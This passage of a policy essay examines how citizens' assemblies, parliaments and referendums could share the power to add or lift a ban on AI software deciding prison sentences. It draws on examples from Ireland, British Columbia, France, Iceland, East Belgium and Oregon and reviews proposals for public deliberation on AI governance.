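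A common worry about minority powers is that the majority will reverse whatever the minority does. Vermeule suggests using these powers for steps that nobody can undo, such as releasing information. For example, a fifth of the members might have the power to make a vendor publish its software's error rates.

Trials before removal address p directly. Ball's objection about superintelligence doesn't apply to sentencing software, because courts can test the software without lifting the ban. Judges would sentence defendants as usual, and the software would produce its own sentence for each case, which nobody would serve. Researchers could change a defendant's name or ethnicity in the file and see whether the software's sentence changed. When the software and the judge disagreed, experienced judges could compare the two sentences without knowing which came from the software. This kind of test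 can't show how defendants would behave after serving the software's sentences, so in a second stage defendants would have to serve them, perhaps only short ones and with a right to have a judge decide instead.

One good result may not be enough. Suppose the legislature starts with p at 50%, a good system would pass a trial nine times in ten, and a bad one would pass one time in five. One pass raises p to about 82%, still below 90%. A second raises it to about 95%, provided the two trials don't share a flaw. Different researchers should therefore run the second trial in different courts. If the ban exists because someone must answer for each sentence, no number of passes will raise p.

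Even a completed trial can be hard to interpret. In 2008 CITES allowed four African countries to sell about 100 tonnes of stockpiled ivory to China and Japan. Solomon Hsiang and Nitin Sekar later estimated that the sale had increased elephant poaching by about two-thirds, but other researchers disputed their analysis. There was only one sale and no comparison group, so researchers could not settle the dispute with the data. Courts could avoid this problem by choosing at random which cases go to the software.

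A trial can also be used to get around the ban. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's whaling programme in the Antarctic, which had killed thousands of whales under research permits, was not for the purposes of scientific research. A vendor could similarly keep a "pilot" of AI sentencing running for years. The law that permits a trial should fix the number of cases, the end date and the pass mark before it starts, and someone other than the vendor should analyse the results.

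## How can several bodies share the power to amend?

Parliaments, voters and citizens' assemblies go wrong in different ways, so one may catch a mistake that another has missed. When the three are combined, an assembly usually proposes a change, parliament turns it into legal text and votes on it, and voters accept or reject the result.

For the ban on AI imposing prison sentences, the assembly could raise the subject even if no party wanted to, and show what a cross-section of the public thinks after hearing the evidence. Legislators would check that the text fits the rest of criminal law and that the courts can afford it, and would have to defend it at the next election. The referendum would let voters reject the proposal if the assembly was unrepresentative or if legislators had changed the text for the worse.

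But each added body can also block a good change. Suppose each of the three bodies, deciding independently, would approve a mistaken removal one time in five and a sensible removal seven times in ten.

| Who must agree | Chance that a mistaken removal passes | Chance that a sensible removal passes |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 20% | 70% |
| All three | 0.8% | 34% |
| Any two of the three | 10% | 78% |

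Requiring all three bodies to agree prevents almost all mistaken removals, but it also blocks about two-thirds of sensible ones. Requiring any two to agree prevents more mistaken removals than a single body would, and blocks fewer sensible ones. These comparisons assume that the bodies decide independently. Real bodies would not, because voters are supposed to learn from the assembly, so the differences would be smaller.

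### Ireland in 2018 and 2024

In 1983 Irish voters added a clause to their constitution that gave a pregnant woman and the unborn an equal right to life, which made abortion illegal in nearly all cases. Most politicians then avoided the subject for decades. In 2016 parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a Supreme Court judge, which spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. Of those voting, 87% opposed keeping the clause as it stood, and 64% wanted abortion to be lawful whatever the woman's reasons, though most of that group wanted a limit on the length of pregnancy.

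A committee of both houses then reviewed the recommendations in the autumn of 2017 and proposed allowing abortion on request up to 12 weeks. The government published an outline of the law it would pass if voters removed the clause, so they knew what they were choosing. On 25 May 2018, 18 months after the assembly's first session on the subject, 66.4% of voters chose to replace the clause with one that lets parliament regulate abortion.

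It's hard to tell how much the assembly changed voters' minds, because public opinion had been moving towards reform for years. The assembly probably did more to convince politicians that they could support a liberal law and keep their seats.

Ireland used the same sequence for two amendments in 2024, and both lost badly. A second assembly of 99 citizens had reported on gender equality in 2021. It recommended replacing a clause about a woman's "life within the home" with one obliging the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community. It also recommended that the constitution protect families not based on marriage.

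The government rewrote both proposals. The care amendment would have required the state only to "strive" to support care, and only care that family members give one another. The family amendment would have extended the constitution's idea of the family to "durable relationships", a term that ministers struggled to define during the campaign. On 8 March 2024, 73.9% of voters rejected the care amendment and 67.7% rejected the family amendment, although all the large parties supported both.

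The care amendment probably lost some of its natural supporters when the government rewrote the assembly's text. Disability campaigners opposed it because they thought the new wording too weak, and conservatives because they preferred the old clause. The assembly's own text might also have lost, since it would have invited arguments about cost, but nobody could find out because voters had only the government's version. If an assembly proposed that "no AI system may sentence a person to prison" and ministers changed this to "the state shall strive to ensure human involvement in sentencing", supporters of the ban would face the same choice between a weak text and none.

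### British Columbia, France and Iceland

British Columbia's citizens' assembly had a chair and 160 members, made up of one man and one woman from each of the 79 electoral districts and two Indigenous members. The government promised in advance to put whatever electoral system the assembly recommended directly to the voters, without letting politicians rewrite it, and did so in 2005.

Politicians instead kept control of the threshold, and by setting it at 60% they defeated a proposal that won 57.7% of the vote. The party that set the threshold won 77 of the 79 seats in the 2001 election with 57.6% of the vote. A government could do the same to an assembly's proposal on AI sentencing by promising not to change the wording and then requiring a larger share of the vote than it would need to win power itself.

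Fred Cutler and colleagues surveyed voters during the British Columbian campaign. Those who knew that the assembly was made up of ordinary citizens were more likely to support its proposal, even if they knew little about the proposal. An assembly can therefore help a referendum pass if voters know about it.

In France, politicians made the final decision on a citizens' assembly's proposals. President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 citizens drawn by lot how to cut greenhouse-gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They met from October 2019 to June 2020 and produced 149 proposals. Macron had promised to pass these on "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to the officials who write regulations. But he immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways.

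Ministers and parliament weakened many of the other proposals. Members had wanted to end domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half. A tax on heavy cars applied from 1,800 kilograms rather than the 1,400 that members had proposed. When the assembly met again in early 2021 to grade the government's response, it gave an average of 3.3 out of 10.

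Lobbying helps explain this. Airlines and carmakers could do little to influence 150 assembly members who had no campaigns to fund, but once the assembly finished, they could lobby the same ministries as before. A vendor of sentencing software could likewise wait for an assembly to finish, then ask for an exception for sentences under two years.

One proposal to amend the French constitution failed without anyone having to vote for the status quo. Members of the Citizens' Convention for Climate wanted to add protection of the climate and biodiversity to Article 1, and President Macron agreed to hold a referendum on it, but the two houses of parliament first had to adopt identical wording. The National Assembly approved a text saying that the Republic "guarantees" this protection, while the Senate insisted on something weaker. The government gave up in July 2021, and the referendum was never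 held.

Iceland's attempt to write a new constitution shows that even a popular vote may not be enough. After the country's banks collapsed in 2008, about 950 people, most of them drawn by lot, met for a day to discuss what the constitution should contain. Voters then elected 25 citizens to write it. The Supreme Court annulled that election over technical faults, so parliament appointed almost all of the winners to a council with the same task. The council worked for four months, publishing each version online and taking public comments, and unanimously agreed on a draft in July 2011.

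In an advisory referendum in October 2012, about two-thirds of those who voted wanted the draft to be the basis of a new constitution. 83% wanted natural resources not already in private hands to become national property, a change that the owners of fishing companies opposed. Turnout was 49%, so opponents could say that only a third of the electorate had supported the draft. Iceland also has a two-parliament rule for amending its constitution, and the old parliament did not pass the text before the election of April 2013. The parties that won the election were less enthusiastic about the draft and did not pursue it.

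### Who should have the last word?

In Ireland and British Columbia, voters made the final decision, but they could only vote yes or no, so whoever wrote the question or set the threshold had already done much to shape the result. In France and Iceland, elected politicians made the final decision, and their most useful power was to leave a proposal without acting on it. A legislator who votes against a popular proposal may have to explain why, but it is much harder to blame anyone in particular when no vote takes place.

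A law on the reserved list could deal with this by giving parliament a deadline, perhaps four months, to vote on the assembly's text. If parliament rejected the text or missed the deadline, the text would go to the voters as the assembly wrote it, and parliament could put its own version next to it on the ballot. Ministers could still argue that their wording was better, but they could no longer prevent people from choosing the original.

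Ireland has also tried including politicians in the assembly. Its Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014 had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. Politicians who had heard the evidence could later explain the proposals to their colleagues. In 2015, 62% of voters approved the convention's best-known recommendation, same-sex marriage, but on the same day 73% rejected its proposal to let people under 35 run for president. If an assembly were considering AI sentencing, including politicians would also make it easier for the vendor to lobby members, because it would already know how to lobby politicians.

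### Standing bodies in East Belgium and Oregon

Each of these assemblies depended on a government wanting one. The German-speaking region of East Belgium, which has fewer than 80,000 people, has removed much of the government's discretion over whether to hold them. In 2019 its parliament unanimously passed a law creating a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people, who serve for 18 months, with a third of them leaving every six months. The council chooses the subjects but doesn't write proposals. It can call up to three citizens' assemblies a year, each with 25 to 50 members drawn by lot. Residents can suggest a subject if they collect 100 signatures.

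After each assembly, the responsible minister and a parliamentary committee must discuss its recommendations with the members in public, give reasons for any they reject, and later report back on what they have done. The recommendations don't bind parliament. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* describes the region as a testing ground for rethinking democracy. However, the region has too few residents to show how the system would cope with a national lobby. The first assemblies dealt with subjects such as nursing care, schools and housing, on which no single company had much to lose.

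It would be useful for a reserved list to have a council choose the subject and an assembly answer the question. A minister who wanted AI to clear a backlog of criminal cases could not prevent an assembly on the subject or call one at a convenient time. Council members have already served in an assembly, so they know how the organisers might steer a discussion. But they serve for longer than assembly members, which gives a vendor more time to get to know them.

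Oregon uses randomly chosen citizens just before a referendum. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, about two dozen voters spend several days questioning both sides of a ballot measure. They then write a one-page advisory statement of findings and arguments, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to every voter.

One of the 2010 reviews was of Measure 73, which set a minimum of 25 years in prison for people repeatedly convicted of serious sex crimes, and 90 days in jail for repeat drunk drivers. After five days, 21 of the 24 panel members opposed it. John Gastil and colleagues then ran an online experiment in which only some voters read the panel's page. About 40% of those who read it supported the measure, compared with roughly two-thirds of the rest.

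The measure still passed with 57% of the vote. Only about four in ten Oregon voters had heard of the review, and fewer had read it, so the page had little effect on the total even though it strongly influenced its readers. Later research by Kristinn Már and Gastil found that reading such pages corrected voters' factual beliefs, even when the facts were awkward for their own party. This finding is encouraging for a referendum on AI sentencing, where voters would have to judge claims about error rates, but the page has to reach them. The reviews have also been rare since 2016, because Oregon's law made them official without giving them a regular budget.

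### What people have proposed for AI

Most proposals for citizens' assemblies on AI concern the technology's development rather than particular decisions. In September 2026 Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed one on how fast the most capable AI systems should advance. Their argument starts from the "stag hunt", a story that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep their posts. If one leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. They would all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others will go for the hare. In the same way, AI developers and their governments might all prefer a slower pace but keep racing because they don't trust one another.

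A small change in how much developers trust each other can determine whether they slow down. Suppose five developers could slow down together, and racing is worth half as much to each as a slowdown that everyone keeps to. A slowdown that someone breaks is worth nothing to those who kept to it. A developer should then slow down only if the chance that all four rivals do so is above one half. If it thinks each rival is 80% likely to slow down, the chance that all four will is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so it races. If it thinks each is 90% likely to, the chance is 66%, so it slows down.

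Landemore and Tang say that developers and governments need assurance more than coercion, and that this takes verification and a witness all sides find credible. Outside evaluators could help, but they can't reassure a rival government if the developers hired them and wrote the standards. An assembly independent of developers and governments is meant to be that witness.

A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had set out how a worldwide process might work:

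1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. AI models turn the answers into a draft within months.
2. People from many countries discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries hold their own citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, which the United Nations would convene, then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier drafts.

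The final document would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) had already suggested combining a global assembly with local ones, citing the European Union's experience with four panels of 200 citizens each.

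The obvious weakness is that the process starts with the companies, which would choose the questions and own the models that summarise the answers. Landemore accepts that this would limit the draft's legitimacy. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 AI models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often expressed more extreme values than the average person's. She defends the draft as a fast first version for slower bodies to correct. That is reasonable if they actually correct it, but people tend to defend a text that already exists, and a company that disliked the third step could praise the first step instead.

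The arrangements that developers are making for themselves also have little independence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up, and will fund, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate safety tests and incident reports. They modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that the brokers' system works only because a federal agency oversees it, and that nobody would oversee the new authority.

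A reserved list needs little of the global design. A country that keeps human judges loses little if its neighbours don't, so it isn't in a stag hunt and doesn't need a witness for all of humanity. As in the global design, though, those whom a decision restricts should neither fund the body that makes it nor write the questions that body considers.

Other proposals differ mainly in how much they let citizens write and how binding the result would be. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* describes a council whose members would be briefed for three months, then serve for two years and select three "constitutions" for AI without drafting any. AI developers, research groups and members of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures could submit texts. Choosing among texts is quicker than writing them, but if every version of a ban has the same loophole,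 the council can't close it. Experts from government and industry would also write the briefing, where an interested party could do the most harm. One Project's *How to Make AI* calls for assemblies with authority to set binding goals and limits, to which Lafont's objection to blind deference would apply.

### Fixed reviews and petitions

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) proposes the mechanisms that best fit a reserved list. Institutions that people already regard as entitled to make law, such as legislatures and public agencies, would publicly adopt the rules for important AI systems. Those rules would include "exclusion zones", meaning things a system may not do. The institution would give its reasons in plain language and revise the rules on a fixed schedule. Anyone could petition for a change between revisions, and the institution would have to respond. If it consulted a citizens'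 assembly, it would have to adopt the recommendations or justify departing from them.

Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean the widespread belief that someone exercises power rightfully, which is closer to acceptance than to a right to decide. The procedures could still serve both, because a duty to respond makes a decision easier to accept and also forces the people who made it to answer for it. Abiri does not say how often the reviews should take place or how many signatures a petition should need, and anyone drawing up a reserved list would have to decide both.

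Petitions are better for additions, because a dangerous new use of AI may need to be banned before the next review date. Scheduled reviews are better for removals, which can wait, and a fixed date prevents a government from choosing a month when the courts are in crisis. Abiri also wants institutions to learn from individual complaints by publishing how appeals end and which rules changed as a result. For example, if appeal courts kept finding that judges had signed machine-drafted sentences without reading them, that record could prompt a review of what "human decision" means in the ban.

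*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies should set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. For example, an assembly could decide years ahead that courts facing a backlog in a crisis may use AI to schedule hearings but not to pass sentence.

### Adding the ban

Suppose a country of ten million people has no rule against AI deciding prison sentences, and any two of three bodies (a citizens' assembly, parliament and the voters) can together add an entry to the list of forbidden decisions.

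1. **Petition, months 1 to 3.** Supporters collect 20,000 signatures. A standing council on the East Belgian model must then call an assembly or publish its reasons for refusing. Parliament can meanwhile pass an ordinary law that bans the practice for two years.
2. **Assembly, months 4 to 10.** An independent office spends three months recruiting 150 members by lottery. They meet for five weekends, hear witnesses whom the vendor and the public defenders have chosen, and vote in secret on a text.
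3. **Parliament, months 11 to 14.** Members hold a recorded vote on that text and nothing else. If it passes unchanged, the ban joins the list.
4. **Referendum, by month 20.** This happens only if parliament rejects the text, changes it or misses the deadline. Voters say yes or no to the assembly's version and to any version from parliament, and say which they prefer if both pass.

The weakest point is the wording. Suppose the members write that no AI system may "sentence a person to prison". The vendor could then sell software whose recommendation takes effect unless a judge objects within a day, and argue in court that the judge did the sentencing. Members who have had five weekends to learn the subject will not foresee every such product. The office could ask the vendor and the defence lawyers to invent ten cases each, have the members decide which ones the ban covers, and publish the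 answers with the text so that judges could later use them to interpret the ban.

If parliament refuses and the question goes to the voters, campaign spending becomes the bigger danger, because the vendor would only have to make voters doubt the proposal. A one-page statement from a separate panel, as in Oregon, would help if the state mailed it to every household on its own instead of printing it at the back of a thick pamphlet.

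### Removing the ban

Suppose the ban has been in force for years and the software has improved. All three bodies must agree before AI may sentence anyone. This rule departs from Rappaport and McGinnis's principle of symmetry, so it needs to be justified on the grounds that lost skills and years lost in prison are hard to restore. For parking fines, the agreement of any two bodies could be enough to add or lift a ban.

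1. **Request, month 1.** Members of parliament or petitioners ask for removal at a fixed review, which takes place every four years.
2. **Trials, months 2 to 24.** Two independent teams test the software in different courts while judges go on deciding every real sentence. An independent office has set the pass mark in advance. If the software fails either trial, the procedure ends.
3. **Assembly, months 25 to 31.** A new group of 150 hears the results. It also hears the argument that a person must answer for each sentence, which no trial can settle. If most members want to keep the ban, it stays.
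4. **Parliament, months 32 to 36.** A simple majority must approve the removal in a recorded vote, as a separate bill.
5. **Referendum, by month 48.** Voters decide by simple majority on a regular polling day, after receiving a page from a separate panel.

The permission then lapses after five years unless parliament renews it, and judges keep sentencing a random tenth of defendants so that the courts don't lose the skill.

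The weakest point here is the evidence, because all three voting bodies rely on the same two trials. If a bad system passes each trial one time in five, and the trials don't share a flaw, it passes both one time in 25. If the bodies all simply follow the results, adding more bodies doesn't lower that rate. The vendor would therefore do best to influence whoever sets the pass mark, years before most people are paying attention. The assembly should have the power to order another trial, and opponents of removal should have public money to examine the data themselves.

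Four years is also a long time to wait if the software really is fairer. If accurate sentencing would spare defendants 830 years of imprisonment annually, a four-year delay means they serve about 3,300 years they would otherwise have been spared. A country that found this intolerable could drop the referendum and save a year, but fewer people would then make the decision. Either way, any change to the procedure itself should have to pass through the same five steps, because otherwise a government that wanted to change the list would abolish the steps first.

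### How the rules compare

The table compares how each rule would handle a proposal to lift the ban on AI deciding prison sentences. The ratings are judgements, and it might be reasonable to reverse some of them for a country with weak parties or a press that isn't independent.

| Rule | Legitimacy | Resistance to capture | Resistance to lobbying | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive acts alone unless the legislature objects | Weak: no elected member has to vote for the change | Weak: one office keeps the list for years | Weak: a vendor has one office to persuade | Fast: a few months |
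| Simple majority in parliament | Good: elected members decide, and their votes count equally | Fair: elections replace members, but committee chairs can stay for years | Weak: 51 votes of 100 are enough, and a large bill can hide the change | Fast: weeks or months |
| Two-thirds in parliament | Fair: members are elected, but 34 can block 66 | Fair: one party can rarely lift the ban alone | Fair: in the vote-buying model, the vendor must spend 2.9 times its opponents' limit, against 2 times under a simple majority | Fast if the parties agree, otherwise perhaps never |
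| Two parliaments with an election between | Good: voters can replace members before the second vote | Fair: one party may win both elections | Fair: the vendor must win twice, but it can outlast volunteers | Slow: from under a year to more than four |
| Popular initiative | Good: voters decide directly, although many defendants can't vote | Fair: nobody can capture a whole electorate, but sponsors write the text | Fair: money can decide a close vote but rarely saves an unpopular proposal | Moderate: a year or two, with the signatures |
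| Citizens' assembly alone | Weak: almost everyone is left out, and members answer to nobody | Fair: members leave quickly, but organisers stay | Good: members have no campaigns to fund and vote in secret | Moderate: six to ten months |
| Any two of assembly, parliament and voters | Good: elected members or the voters must always agree | Good: capturing one body is not enough | Fair: a vendor can concentrate on the two easiest | Moderate: 14 to 20 months |
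| Assembly, parliament and voters, after trials | Good: all three consent, though any one can preserve a ban that most people oppose | Good: three bodies would have to fail, but they share the same evidence | Good: the vendor must win every vote | Slow: about four years |
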